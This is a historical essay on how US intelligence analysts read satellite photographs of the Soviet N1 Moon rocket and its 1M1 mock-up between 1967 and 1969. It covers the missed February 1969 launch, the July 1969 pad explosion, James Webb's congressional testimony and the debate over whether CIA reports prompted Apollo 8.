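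It is hard to say how much the photograph contributed to the new dates, because the agencies cited only "additional evidence and further analysis". In March 1967 they expected the launch system to be ready for tests in about mid-1968, and by December they expected a first launch in the latter part of 1968. That is a delay of a few months, but the earliest landing date moved by about a year, so most of that shift must have come from something other than the launch delay.

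The most likely explanation is the Soviets' trouble with spacecraft. In April 1967, a month after the original estimate, the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on the first flight of the new Soyuz spacecraft, and a year later the Soviets had still not resumed manned flights. On 22 November 1967, the day crews at Tyuratam were fitting 1M1 to its transporter, a first attempt to send an unmanned spacecraft around the Moon failed at launch. In March 1968 the Soviets flew Zond 4 on a simulated lunar journey, and American analysts believed that they failed to recover it. These setbacks all appear in the June 1969 estimate, in which the agencies also said that failures of the smaller Proton rocket had delayed Soviet work on returning from the Moon. The agencies probably reasoned similarly in April 1968.

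The photograph was consistent with a later launch date, but the analysts made less use of it than they could have. They had identified the rocket as a mock-up but still expected a launch in the second half of 1968. Nearly eighteen months had passed between NASA's mock-up and the first Saturn V flight, and the same interval counted from late November 1967 gives May 1969. The N1 first flew on 21 February 1969, between seven weeks and nearly eight months later than they had forecast. The American example would at least have warned them that a rocket might need more than a year to get from a successful fit check to its first flight.

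### How a correct judgement became a story about a mistake

By 27 December the analysts had correctly told the president, in the Brief, that the rocket was probably a mock-up. NASA's later account leaves this out. According to NASA, the imagery appeared to show that the Soviets were close to a flight test, but "could not reveal whether this particular rocket was just a mockup". This is fair as a comment on one coarse photograph, which could not prove that the rocket had no working engines, and the analysts were right to write "probably". But most readers will take NASA to mean that the Americans did not know what they were looking at, which the Brief contradicts.

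NASA is right that the Americans expected the flight test too early, but "close" is a generous word for a launch that the analysts placed six to twelve months away. According to NASA's own account, the Soviets hoped to fly in the first half of 1968, so the American forecast was more cautious than the Soviet one and proved more accurate. NASA also writes that the picture could not show that the Soviets were many months behind, but the analysts had already judged without it, in March 1967, that the Soviet programme was probably not competing with Apollo's original schedule.

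The story that the analysts made a mistake may have arisen partly from the order in which the evidence came out. FAS put the CORONA picture on its website in January 1997, with a caption that identified the rocket as 1M1. In 2004 Day and Siddiqi described the interpreters' first sight of the "J vehicle", the CIA's name for the N1, and used Russian sources to show that it was a model that could not fly. Day also described the CIA's first glimpse of Big Mother in an article that year for the Air & Space Forces Association. None of these accounts included the analysts' own verdict, because the CIA did not release Johnson's Daily Briefs until 2015, as David records. A reader who knew that the Americans had seen a giant rocket, and that it was a mock-up, could easily have assumed that they took it for a real one. This is a guess from the dates of publication, and the story may have begun elsewhere.

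There were reasons to doubt it even before 2015. Day wrote in his 2004 article that some of the rockets seen on the pad during 1968 may have been mock-ups. He added that the Soviets seemed to be using the rocket to check its fit with the ground equipment, and that there was no sign of an imminent launch.

The Americans used "J vehicle" for both the mock-up and the flight vehicles, which makes their reports easy to misread. In the June 1969 estimate, the agencies wrote that "a J-vehicle" had appeared on the pad several times since December 1967, and that at other times the pad had been empty. They concluded in the same sentence that the Soviets were testing the equipment for erecting and checking the rocket. A year and a half after the first picture, they still thought it had shown a rehearsal rather than a rocket ready to launch.

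Short retellings still leave out that the analysts thought the rocket was a mock-up. Vick and Day wrote in 2016 that the December Brief reported "a large rocket", without mentioning this judgement. A 2026 Space Review article on photographs of the N1 says that the big rocket made an appearance and adds in brackets that it was "actually an engineering test model". This is accurate, but it can read as a historian correcting the analysts, who had said the same thing at the time.

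### What is still secret

The sharpest pictures of 1M1 on its pad may not be public. Day and Siddiqi write that GAMBIT photographed the rocket there in December 1967, but in a note they call this only probable, because any such picture was still classified. A retired CIA analyst told them he used to keep a GAMBIT picture of the N1, taken from about 20 degrees off vertical, in a locked desk. He thought it might date from that December but no longer remembered the details. The US government has since released GAMBIT pictures from August and September 1968. According to The Space Review, the best satellite photographs of the launch complex remain unreleased.

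Russian archives are only partly open too. An album that Korolev's former design bureau prepared in 1969 contains a couple of dozen photographs of 1M1 and of the first N1 to fly, some taken inside the assembly building, where American satellites could not see. The researcher Pavel Shubin found it in an archive in 2017 or 2018, and better scans have appeared since. Siddiqi told The Space Review that two more albums, in colour, are still classified. They reportedly hold about a hundred better pictures.

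The most important gap in the evidence for judging the analysts is in the US Air Force's files. Photo-interpreters in Washington were responsible for studying launch sites and other ground facilities, and the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Dayton, Ohio, was responsible for the technical study of the missiles. Day and Siddiqi wrote in 2004 that none of the division's reports on the N1 had been declassified, although its results clearly went into the National Intelligence Estimates, according to The Space Review.

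The Air Force's present intelligence centre has since released some papers, which Pesavento (2012) describes in *Monitoring the Soviet space program*. One is a drawing from February 1969 that shows the rocket beside its service tower, including the covers over the fuel lines that run down the outside of the first two stages. Two others, from November 1971, deal with that year's launch failure and repairs to the damaged pad. They all date from more than a year after the mock-up first appeared.

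The Brief of 27 December therefore shows what the CIA told the president, but not that every American analyst agreed. A specialist in Dayton may have looked at the same film and concluded that the rocket was almost ready to fly. If so, the evidence is probably in reports the Air Force has not released.

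## 1968 and 1969: the mock-up returns and a launch is missed

CIA analysts may have mistaken the mock-up for a flight vehicle in August 1968. GAMBIT satellites were now photographing Complex J in much finer detail than CORONA had the previous winter, and some of the pictures went to President Johnson with his Daily Brief. Vick and Day describe two of them. One, taken in March, shows the steel latticework of the service tower, which the analysts labelled as 445 feet tall. The other, taken on 11 August, shows a large rocket on the pad through summer haze. The analysts labelled it "New Space Booster", and The Space Review quotes their comment that it "may be due for its first flight test".

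Eight months earlier they had told Johnson that the rocket on the pad was probably a mock-up. None of the historians who describe the August Brief mentions a similar warning. If the August rocket was 1M1 again, the August episode is a better example of the usual story than the December picture.

The date of the Brief is slightly uncertain. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*, the picture was on Johnson's desk on 22 August. The released copy of the next day's Brief, the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief 23 August 1968* (1968), lists "Soviet Union" as its third item, but the agency has withheld the text, which may or may not concern the rocket. Vick and Day write that the picture was less than two weeks old when Johnson received it, which fits either date.

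### Which rocket was it?

Charles Vick, who has studied the N1 for many years, thinks the rocket in the GAMBIT picture was the mock-up, 1M1. Vick, Berman and colleagues (1997) identify 1M1 in two CORONA pictures, one from 9 August (*SL-X-15, N1-L3 (1M1) on the Launch Pad*) and a clearer one from 16 August (*SL-X-15/N1-L3*). The GAMBIT picture was taken between these dates, so Johnson was looking at the same vehicle unless the crews swapped rockets within the week, which no account mentions.

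By this account, the Soviets had sent a flight vehicle called 4L to the pad on 7 May and planned to launch it in September, but hairline cracks then spread through the liquid-oxygen tank of its first stage. Crews took 4L back indoors in June, stripped its first stage for parts and replaced the upper stages of the mock-up, 1M1, with flight hardware. They then took 1M1 out again to practise aligning the guidance system. The rocket on the pad in August therefore had upper stages meant for flight on top of a first stage that could not fly.

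*Chronology*, a list of spaceflight events on the Astronautix website, gives the same sequence. It may not be independent confirmation, because its wording is close to Vick's and it cites a single source for both its entries on the rocket for that quarter.

The paint does not help much in telling 1M1 from 4L. Vick and colleagues describe 1M1 as grey on the first two stages, grey and white on the third, and white above, but they say 4L had the same colours. The identification therefore depends on Russian accounts of which rocket left the building and when, and these accounts conflict.

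According to RussianSpaceWeb, the rocket that went out on 7 May was 3L, the one that eventually flew. It stayed on the pad through May and June, then went back for electrical tests. RussianSpaceWeb also mentions cracks, but in a load-bearing ring of the first stage. Engineers found them in 1967 and took almost a year to deal with them.

| Period in 1968 | Vick and colleagues | *Chronology* | Other accounts |
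|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | Flight vehicle 4L | Flight vehicle 4L | Flight vehicle 3L (RussianSpaceWeb) |
| August | 1M1 | 1M1 | An N1, with no number given (RussianSpaceWeb) |
| September | 1M1's stay ended in August | 1M1 | The rocket that flew in February 1969 (The Space Review) |

Whichever flight vehicle went out in May was probably back indoors by the start of July, so the rocket on the pad in August was most likely the mock-up, 1M1. The identity of the September rocket is much less certain. A GAMBIT satellite took the best picture yet of an N1 on 19 September, and the rocket was still on the pad on the 24th. The Space Review treats it as the one that flew the following February, but if *Chronology* is right that 1M1 stayed until the end of September, it was also the mock-up.

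The Soviets continued to mix parts that autumn. According to a second caption titled *SL-X-15/N1-L3* (Vick, Berman and colleagues, 1997), crews put the flight payload of 3L on top of 1M1's three stages in November and sent the combination to the pad, where CORONA photographed it on 15 December. Even a specialist with Russian sources cannot always tell which rocket a picture shows. FAS's *5L-X-15/N1-L3 all white 1M1, 3 stages* identifies the rocket in a September 1969 picture as either the mock-up or a flight vehicle called 6L.

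### How wrong was the August forecast?

If Vick is right, the analysts misjudged the object in August, but their forecast was reasonable. The N1 flew six months later, which is late for a rocket that "may be due" for a test, although Vick says the Soviets themselves had planned a September launch. According to RussianSpaceWeb, two official sub-commissions had drawn up papers by 1 August certifying the rocket and its lunar payload for flight. Someone who had read those papers might well have predicted an earlier launch than the CIA did.

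The analysts also seem to have had no picture of the flight vehicle, 4L, from its weeks outside. David counts the picture of 11 August as only the second American photograph of the rocket, and Vick and colleagues know of no CORONA picture of 4L. According to *Chronology*, American photographic satellites went up on 1 May, 5 June and 20 June, but the first and last returned some out-of-focus film. If the analysts had seen a rocket on the pad in May, an empty pad in early summer and a rocket again in August, they would have had some reason to suspect a setback, although no satellite picture could have shown them a crack in a tank.

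The analysts were more cautious in November. They gave Johnson a drawing of the Soviet rocket beside the Saturn V and told him that the Soviet rocket was approaching its first flight test. Satellites had photographed it on the pad three times, presumably in December, August and September, but a recent mission had shown it back in the assembly building. The analysts wrote that the first launch "still could be several months away", and it came about three months later. NASA was by then preparing to send Apollo 8 around the Moon.

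One of Johnson's last Briefs, on 3 January 1969, reported that the rocket was back on the pad. It said the first test could come "within the next few months" if the checkout went well, and the test took place seven weeks later.

These two forecasts were good, although the rocket in the latest pictures may have been the combination of 1M1 and 3L's payload. In the passage that Pesavento quotes from the January Brief, the analysts wrote that satellites had photographed "the booster" several times, as if it were always the same rocket. In December 1967 they had distinguished carefully between the mock-up and the eventual rocket, but they did not do so here. This did little harm to the forecasts, probably because repeated trips to the pad by any version of the N1 meant that the crews and equipment were getting closer to a launch.

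### The launch of 21 February 1969

On the Soviet side, Yuri Mozhorin's institute calculated the N1's chances on its first flight from the failure records of thirty Soviet missiles and space rockets. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the probability that the mission would complete all its tasks was barely 1 per cent, or 16 per cent on the most optimistic assumptions. Mozhorin thought it politically suicidal to present these figures, so he ordered a new calculation that left out failures caused by poor quality control and operators' mistakes. This gave 67 per cent, with a margin from 38 to 90.

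When he presented the second result to the launch commission, its members were silent. Nikolai Pilyugin, responsible for the flight control system, objected that nobody could approve a rocket so likely to fail. He proposed ignoring the historical record and relying on senior managers' personal assurances that their systems would work. Most of the commission agreed.

Crews rolled 3L out to the pad on 9 February and worked on it in temperatures down to minus 30 degrees. It lifted off at 12:18 Moscow time on 21 February. Two of the thirty first-stage engines shut down in the first seconds, and the other twenty-eight stopped after about 69 seconds. The rocket reached a height of 14 kilometres, then hit the steppe 52 kilometres north-east of the pad about three minutes after lift-off.

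American intelligence had expected a Soviet launch that week. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, followed the Soviet ships that tracked and recovered spacecraft. The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 1)* reconstructs what NSA analysts knew from the agency's declassified cables. On 6 February they gave the 17th as the most likely date for an unmanned flight around the Moon. By the 15th they had changed this to the 21st or 22nd because of the ships' positions. On the 21st Soviet civil aviation authorities temporarily closed the area around Tyuratam to aircraft. In a summary dated the same day, when the N1 had launched or was about to, NSA analysts reported "Major Soviet Space Event Cancelled".

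### Why the Americans missed it

The Soviets had planned two launches, but the NSA analysts were looking for only one. On 19 February a Proton, the smaller rocket that the Soviets used for their unmanned Moon flights, took off with a robotic lunar rover and exploded. The Americans missed this launch as well, and they inferred from the support ships' departure that the Soviets had called off a single mission.

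Ships were good evidence of an approaching launch but poor evidence of what happened next, because they would leave their stations after either a cancellation or an early failure. The analysts understood this. In one cable they thought a cancellation on the 19th most likely, but allowed that the rocket, a Proton, might have taken off and "failed very early in flight", which is what had happened.

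The ships also gave little indication of which rocket the Soviets meant to use. The N1's payload on this flight was a modified version of the spacecraft that the Proton had been sending around the Moon, so it needed similar tracking and recovery. NSA analysts expected "an unmanned but man-related recoverable spacecraft" to enter a parking orbit around the Earth before leaving it. That describes the N1's mission better than the Proton's, whose rover would not return. But the Americans had never seen preparations for an N1 launch, so they had no earlier pattern for comparison.

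Radar could not help at such a low altitude. A powerful American radar in Turkey regularly tracked launches from Tyuratam, but it was about 2,000 kilometres away, and the curve of the Earth hid the lower part of every flight. Roughly:

hidden height = distance² ÷ (2 × radius of the Earth)

For a distance of 2,000 kilometres and a radius of 6,371 kilometres, this gives about 310 kilometres. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly, which lowers the figure, but not nearly as far as 14 kilometres.

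It is harder to explain why the listening posts missed the launch. Pesavento describes how the NSA recorded a later Proton launch in great detail, beginning with signals from the rocket several minutes before lift-off. Nothing declassified so far explains why the NSA did not pick up similar signals from the N1 in February 1969. The posts may have been unable to receive them then, or the relevant passages may be among the many deletions in the cables.

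Photographs did not reveal the launch because the N1 left its pad undamaged and crashed 52 kilometres away. *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*, in The Space Review, points out that interpreters studying the launch site had no reason to search the steppe that far away. An earlier article in the same magazine says instead that the debris was too scattered to spot. The first explanation is more convincing because Soviet search teams found a main crash site as well as smaller pieces.

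The Soviets announced nothing. Mozhorin had drafted press statements for several outcomes, but only for flights that at least reached orbit, where the large payload would be impossible to hide. The Americans could therefore expect to learn of a success but might easily miss a failure. Their count of Proton flights shows the same bias. In June 1969 they put the Proton's record at seven failures in eleven launches, which presumably leaves out the Proton that exploded on 19 February.

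Satellites that detected heat from rocket engines later closed this gap. Pesavento reports that an American infrared satellite recorded the third N1's failed flight in June 1971 for 165 seconds, from ignition to the burning wreckage. That rocket rose to about 17 kilometres, only slightly higher than the one the Americans had missed.

### "Not yet gotten underway"

The missed launch led to an error in the National Intelligence Estimate of 19 June 1969. The rocket had crashed four months earlier, but the Estimate stated that flight tests of the J vehicle had been due to begin in 1968 and "have not yet gotten underway". It judged that the first test could come at any time and reported "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties".

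The August Brief had probably made the programme look closer to flight than it was. The June estimate made it look less advanced in its testing, but also less troubled, than it was. The June error mattered more for judging the rocket. Had the agencies detected the launch, which ended in a crash after little more than a minute, they would have learned that the Soviets were willing to fly the rocket and that its first stage did not yet work. The Soviets had never fired the whole first stage on the ground, but the agencies wrote that they did not know whether such a test had taken place.

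The error had little effect on the forecast of a Moon landing. The agencies said they had expected flights to start as soon as the launch site was complete, in mid-1968. Because they had seen none, and the Proton's failures had delayed work on returning from the Moon, they ruled out a landing attempt in 1970. They now thought one unlikely before 1972, although late 1971 remained possible. They were right to expect a delay, but they based this partly on the false belief that no N1 had flown. Knowing about the crash would have given them another reason to push the date back.

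They probably still overestimated Soviet production. They believed the Soviets might already have completed two J vehicles and could build at most four a year. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the Soviets had scheduled four N1 launches for 1969, in February, April, June and November, but carried out only two.

### A rocket with no escape tower

On 11 June, eight days before the agencies issued that estimate, a GAMBIT satellite photographed another N1 on the pad. Interpreters probably saw the film late in the month. According to The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 2)*, they could easily tell that it was not a flight vehicle because it lacked the escape tower they had seen on earlier flight vehicles on the pad.

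The mock-up had lacked a tower in December 1967 too, but the interpreters then had no other N1 to compare it with. By June 1969 they had much sharper pictures and a few earlier sightings.

A missing tower was better evidence than a tower in place. The Soviets had prepared their first N1 for launch with a tower, so a rocket without one was not in that state, but a rocket with one might still be a test vehicle. If Vick is right about August 1968, some of the "flight vehicles" that the interpreters remembered were 1M1 with flight hardware on top, which may be why the analysts thought it was ready to fly. Even 3L may not have carried a working tower. RussianSpaceWeb reports that sources disagree, and that the historian Vladimir Antipov, citing a technical report on 3L's preparation, says the tower was a mock-up.

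The interpreters identified the June rocket correctly, but they could learn little about the schedule from the picture. A few days after the satellite passed, the Soviets rolled out a flight vehicle, 5L, which was probably already on the pad by the time the interpreters were examining the picture. For a short time both rockets stood on the two pads, and Soviet photographers took pictures of them from a helicopter. On 22 June crews took the non-flight rocket back indoors and left 5L to be prepared for launch.

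### The explosion of 3 July

The first signs of the next launch were much like those in February. On 27 June NSA analysts reported that ships were moving into the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, apparently for an unmanned flight around the Moon in the first week of July. By 1 July two of the ships were in position to support a departure from Earth orbit on the 5th or 6th. The analysts again expected the rocket to be a Proton.

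5L took off late in the evening of 3 July, Moscow time. It rose a few hundred metres, lost power, fell back and exploded, wrecking the pad. Many Soviet officials and cosmonauts watched. The next day some of them attended the Independence Day party at the American embassy in Moscow, where none mentioned the explosion. Dino Brugioni, a senior official at the photo-interpretation centre, recalled that the CIA used to brief the ambassador on what to listen for on such occasions, and that the ambassador reported nothing unusual.

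At first the NSA was as unsure of what had happened as it had been in February. In a cable on 3 July its analysts wrote that the launch site had been active and the ships were in place, but they had no sign of a launch and no strong evidence of an early failure. After the ships left their stations, the analysts reported a "probable early in-flight failure", though they could not exclude a cancelled countdown. On 5 July they added that the ships had received what might have been a coded message ending the operation. They still thought the rocket was possibly a Proton.

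In President Nixon's Daily Brief of 5 July, the CIA said more firmly that a major unmanned launch towards the Moon had failed on 3 July, in an explosion on the pad or soon after lift-off. The brief did not name the rocket.

Intercepted messages supplied part of the answer. In a bulletin of 15 August, CIA analysts wrote that communications on 3 July had revealed a failure on the pad or early in flight. Deletions obscure the next passage, but The Space Review takes it to mean that the exploding rocket was larger than a Proton. Melvin Laird, defence secretary in 1969, also recalled intercepts about the explosion in a 2007 interview with Vick. Brugioni remembered two other sources: a tremor detected by instruments around the Soviet Union and an image from a military weather satellite. No declassified document confirms either.

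A photograph that CORONA took on 3 August settled the matter. It reached the interpreter Jack Rooney about the middle of the month, and his shout when he saw it brought colleagues over to his microscope. The gratings over the exhaust trenches were gone, one of the two lightning towers was down, and scorch marks surrounded the hole in the middle of the pad. The damage was large enough to see even on CORONA's coarse film.

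The photograph showed which rocket had exploded, because the damage was at Complex J and the Soviets launched Protons from Complex G, elsewhere at Tyuratam. The Americans had already learned the approximate date and type of mission from the ships, and of an explosion from the intercepts. Six weeks after the event, the CIA reported it in an August bulletin titled "Largest Soviet Booster Explodes at Complex J".

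The Americans detected the July failure because the rocket, 5L, fell on a place that interpreters checked in every new set of pictures, and the damage was still there a month later. Their ability to detect failed launches had not improved much since February. If 5L had flown for another minute, it too might have come down on empty steppe, and the NSA would probably have reported another apparent cancellation.

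The public learned of the explosion that November, while Apollo 12's astronauts were on the Moon. Time's *The Moon Disaster at Tyuratum* cited American intelligence sources and gave the rocket's thrust as 10 million pounds, which was closer to the true figure than the 12 to 14 million in the secret June estimate.

Discovering the July explosion did not clearly lead the agencies to the February flight. Sayre Stevens recalled in 2003 that interpreters began to look farther from the pads after July and found wreckage, but nobody could tell when it had fallen. If he remembered correctly, finding it did not change what the CIA told the president. Day's *Mister President, their rocket blew up* quotes a Brief of 7 May 1970 in which the analysts told Nixon that the first rocket of this type to be tested had blown up on its pad, when it was actually the second.

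## What NASA did with the intelligence

James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 until the autumn of 1968, had access to the CIA's best information on the Soviet rocket. According to The Space Review's *Webb's Giant*, the CIA let him see its satellite photographs and even technical details of the satellites. The CIA's analysts briefed him regularly, and unlike them, he could talk about the rocket in public.

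At first Webb's public statements roughly matched what the analysts believed. In May 1964 he spoke of "some evidence" of a larger Soviet rocket but said he could not yet be sure. By October he was calling the evidence "increasing" and expected a flight test by 1967 or 1968. He then apparently said nothing in public about the rocket for more than two years. NASA's budget was at its peak, and The Space Review suggests that he had no reason to mention the rocket, though someone may also have advised him to keep quiet.

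In private he was still asking how likely the Soviets were to compete with Apollo for a landing, and in September 1965 he wrote to the CIA about it. Sherman Kent, who headed the agency's Office of National Estimates, drafted a reply saying that they were probably not competing but might speed up if Apollo slipped. Someone wrote beside this, "They also might not." The Space Review reports that NASA never received any version of the draft because the CIA passed the question to a new advisory panel. The panel judged that if the Soviets were trying for a landing at all, they were 0 to 18 months behind.

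### What Webb told Congress

In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts, and Congress began to examine NASA's budget more closely. That July, Webb spoke about the Soviet rocket to the Senate subcommittee that handled NASA's funding. He discussed it again at a news conference in Houston in October and before the House space committee in February 1968. The table compares his words, as quoted in The Space Review, with what the intelligence agencies were writing in secret.

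| Date | Webb in public | Secret documents |
|---|---|---|
| July 1967 | The Soviets were preparing to launch a booster "larger than the Saturn V" | March 1967 estimate: launch system ready for tests in about mid-1968; landing most likely in 1970 or 1971 and probably not meant to compete with Apollo |
| October 1967 | They were preparing to fly boosters "bigger than the Saturn V with appropriate payloads" | CIA overview, October 1967: a landing was the likeliest focus of the next five years, but the rocket could also launch a large space station |
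| February 1968 | "During 1968, or shortly thereafter", they would have a booster with more than 10 million pounds of thrust | Daily Brief, December 1967: probably a mock-up on the pad; first launch expected in the latter part of 1968 |

Webb went little further than the analysts in describing the rocket's size. Their March 1967 thrust range was entirely above the Saturn V's thrust. His later figure of more than ten million pounds was less cautious, because the analysts' range started below that and described only what the launch site could accommodate.

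A rocket can have more thrust than the Saturn V and still carry less. The Air & Space Forces Association points out that the Saturn V had powerful upper stages and that American payloads were light. The *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967* reported that the Soviets used heavier equipment and had not yet flown high-energy propellants, which they might have ready for manned flights in about 1970. Webb's comparison was accurate about thrust, but it implied that the Soviet rocket would also be more capable.

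Webb made his strongest claim in July 1967, when he told senators that the rocket would give the Soviets "the image and capability for the next several years of being ahead". The intelligence agencies expected more spectacular Soviet flights over the next five years. But they thought the Soviets lacked the technical and economic resources for all their space projects at once, and that a landing programme and a large space station would have to take turns using the new rocket. Webb didn't mention these constraints in the passages that The Space Review quotes, or the judgement that mattered most to the race, that the Soviets were probably not trying to land on Apollo's schedule.

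The analysts expected a first test launch in late 1968, followed by at least a year of flights before the rocket could carry people. In his February statement, Webb said the Soviets would "have available" a booster by about then, which a member of Congress could easily have taken to mean a working one.

Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA centre that developed the Saturn V, told the same House committee that the Soviets were "at most a year behind us". The Space Review finds this entirely consistent with the latest intelligence. That is right if von Braun meant the rockets, since the first Saturn V had flown in November 1967 and the analysts expected the first N1 about a year later. If he meant the landing, he understated the American lead, because NASA planned to land in late 1969 and the agencies were about to move the likely Soviet date to more than a year after that.

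### Why he spoke, and what the CIA checked

Webb's testimony clearly showed his interest in the budget. When he told the senators about the Soviet rocket, he also told them that NASA was cutting 5,000 workers a month while the Soviets were adding to theirs. He spoke about the rocket more when money was short than when it was plentiful. A rival had been useful to NASA for years. In 1963, when news reached Washington that the Soviets had no plan for a landing, the press accused NASA of "racing itself" at the taxpayers' expense, according to The Space Review.

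Webb may still have believed what he said. The evidence for a giant rocket had grown much stronger since 1965, so he had more to report. He had also passed up one chance to publicise it. In September 1966, he was touring Europe when American newspapers reported that the Soviets were building a rocket more powerful than the Saturn V. He flew home early, telling President Johnson that it would be unwise to face the European press on the subject. The Space Review suggests that he wanted to avoid overshadowing Johnson's upcoming announcement on space cooperation with West Germany.

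According to *Mouth wide shut* in The Space Review, the CIA cleared Webb's testimony. In late February 1968, two CIA officials, one of them a lawyer who dealt with Congress, also visited NASA to review what Webb had told the House committee earlier that month. Whether they objected to anything is unknown.

A telephone call that September helps show what clearance meant in practice. Von Braun was about to appear on CBS radio and expected questions about Zond 5, an unmanned Soviet spacecraft that had just flown around the Moon and returned to Earth. He rang David Brandwein, the head of the CIA's Foreign Missile and Space Analysis Center, on a secure line. Brandwein wrote up the call in the CIA's *Telephone Conversation with Dr. Wernher von Braun, Director, Marshall Space Flight Center* (1968). He helped von Braun with Zond 5, which the Soviets had announced, and warned him not to claim that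 the spacecraft could have landed on the Moon or even orbited it. When von Braun asked about the giant rocket, Brandwein replied that the information was still highly classified because all of it came from satellites, but that von Braun could safely quote what Webb had already told Congress.

The CIA did sometimes correct an exaggeration before an official made it. On the giant rocket, though, Brandwein was concerned about secrecy. An official could repeat Webb's words without revealing anything new about the satellites, whether or not those words fairly described the estimate. There is no known record of the CIA asking Webb to add that the Soviets were probably not competing with Apollo. That judgement was also secret, so he may not have been free to mention it, although no one seems to know whether he asked for permission.

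### "Webb's Giant"

Reporters and congressional staff called the rocket "Webb's Giant" or "the James E. Webb Memorial Rocket". They had some reason to joke. Webb was asking for money at the time, and he could not say how he knew about the rocket because the government would not admit that its reconnaissance satellites existed. Listeners are right to give less weight to a claim that nobody else can check when the official making it has an obvious interest, but those who concluded that Webb had made the rocket up were wrong.

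The sceptics could not see the secret photographs, which would have shown that the rocket was real, or the secret estimate, which would have shown that it was less of a threat to Apollo than Webb made it sound. They suspected an exaggeration, but they questioned whether the rocket existed rather than how much it threatened Apollo.

The joke persisted because the N1 always failed before reaching orbit, where anyone could have tracked it. After Apollo 11, *Pravda* declared that the Americans had won a race with themselves, and many Western journalists came to believe it, including the CBS anchorman Walter Cronkite. The Soviet government did not acknowledge its landing programme until 1989.

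### Did the CIA send Apollo 8 to the Moon?

In December 1968 Apollo 8 took three astronauts into orbit around the Moon, on only the third flight of a Saturn V. Two months earlier Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, had written that the likely flight was "a result of the direct intelligence support" Brandwein's centre had given NASA. He wrote this in a memorandum on the centre's work that year, and said much the same at a morning meeting at the agency in late October. The memorandum was not released until 2003, and The Space Review says that researchers then overlooked it for years.

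Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, also believed that intelligence prompted the flight. In his 1988 autobiography he recalled that Deke Slayton, who assigned the crews, summoned him to Houston in August. Slayton told him that the CIA had just heard of Soviet plans for "a lunar fly-by before the end of the year", and asked whether he would take Apollo 8 to the Moon.

Such a flight would have used the Proton, a smaller rocket than the N1. *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, distinguishes two Soviet lunar programmes. One was to land cosmonauts on the Moon with the N1. The other, known publicly as Zond, was to send them once around the Moon and straight home on a Proton, and it was much further along. In their April 1968 update, the American agencies judged a manned Zond flight unlikely before the second half of 1968 and more likely in 1969. If Borman remembered Slayton's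 words correctly, either the CIA had learned something new over the summer, or Slayton or someone before him had presented the earliest possible date as a Soviet plan.

NASA had reasons of its own for the change. The lunar module, which would take two astronauts down to the surface, was late. The first one meant to carry a crew reached Florida in June 1968 with so many faults that it could not fly before early 1969. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, faced a gap of several months and a landing deadline at the end of 1969. Another flight around the Earth without the module would teach NASA little, but a flight to the Moon would test navigation and communications at the distance where the landing crews would need them.

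The idea was not new either. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records that Low and the flight operations director, Christopher Kraft, had been pushing for an early flight to lunar orbit since late 1967. Low recalled that using this rocket and spacecraft without the module "first occurred to me as a contingency mission" in June or July.

He kept it mostly to himself until he could be more confident in the Saturn V. On the rocket's second flight, in April 1968, the first stage had shaken violently along its length, a problem called pogo. Two of the second stage's five engines had then shut down early, and the third stage's engine had failed to restart. "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon", von Braun said. According to NASA, engineers found that they had accidentally tuned two of the first-stage engines to the same frequency, which made the shaking worse. They retuned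 the engines and put helium into cavities in the oxygen lines, where it worked as a shock absorber. NASA's Apollo director, Samuel Phillips, accepted this solution on 15 July. In August, ground firings confirmed it and showed that redesigned fuel lines worked in the upper-stage engines.

The repairs made a Moon flight possible, and the module's delay gave Low a reason to propose one. On 7 August he asked Kraft to work out a flight plan. Two days later he proposed the idea to his director in Houston, and that afternoon he presented it to von Braun and others in Huntsville. The satellite picture of an N1 that Johnson saw later that month dates from 11 August, so it cannot have prompted the proposal.

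The managers met again in Washington on 14 August. Thomas Paine, Webb's deputy, reminded them that they had recently been unsure whether to put a crew on this Saturn V, and asked each for an opinion. *Chariots for Apollo* summarises twelve answers, and none mentions the Soviets. Slayton said it was the only chance of reaching the Moon before the end of 1969. Von Braun said that once NASA had decided to put people on the rocket, it did not matter how far they went.

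Webb was in Vienna for a United Nations conference, and the plan's boldness shocked him. He let preparations go ahead but deferred final approval until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit. Apollo 7 flew in October, after Webb had left NASA, and Paine approved the plan on 11 November.

### How historians weigh the Soviet threat

In their 1989 book *Apollo: the Race to the Moon*, Charles Murray and Catherine Bly Cox spent ten pages on the decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon. They attributed it overwhelmingly to the schedule and did not mention the Soviet flights. Articles in The Space Review have differed on the question. An earlier one calls Zond a supporting but not decisive factor, while *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* concludes that it played "no direct role". *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history*, from April 2026, also favours the schedule but allows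 that the CIA may have given NASA new information in June or July.

Some accounts disagree. According to Audioboom's description of a podcast, Bob Zimmerman argues that CIA warnings of an imminent Soviet flight drove NASA to take the risk. NASA's *50 Years Ago* puts the lunar module's delay first and adds that intelligence reports of a possible Soviet flight complicated matters.

The case for the CIA's influence rests mainly on Duckett and Borman, and neither was in a good position to know. Duckett was listing his own directorate's achievements. He could know that his staff had briefed NASA, but not how much the briefing had influenced Low. Borman was repeating a conversation twenty years later, and Slayton does not mention the Russians in his own account of it. Slayton may still have mentioned them to Borman, perhaps because it was a good way to persuade a test pilot.

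On the other side, neither NASA's official records nor Low's diary mentions a Soviet flight around the Moon as a reason, but these papers were unclassified, so Low could not have put secret intelligence in them. The Space Review replies that he could have mentioned Zond 4, which newspapers had covered in March. This is a fair point, although a manager who had just heard something more alarming in a secret briefing might have preferred to write nothing.

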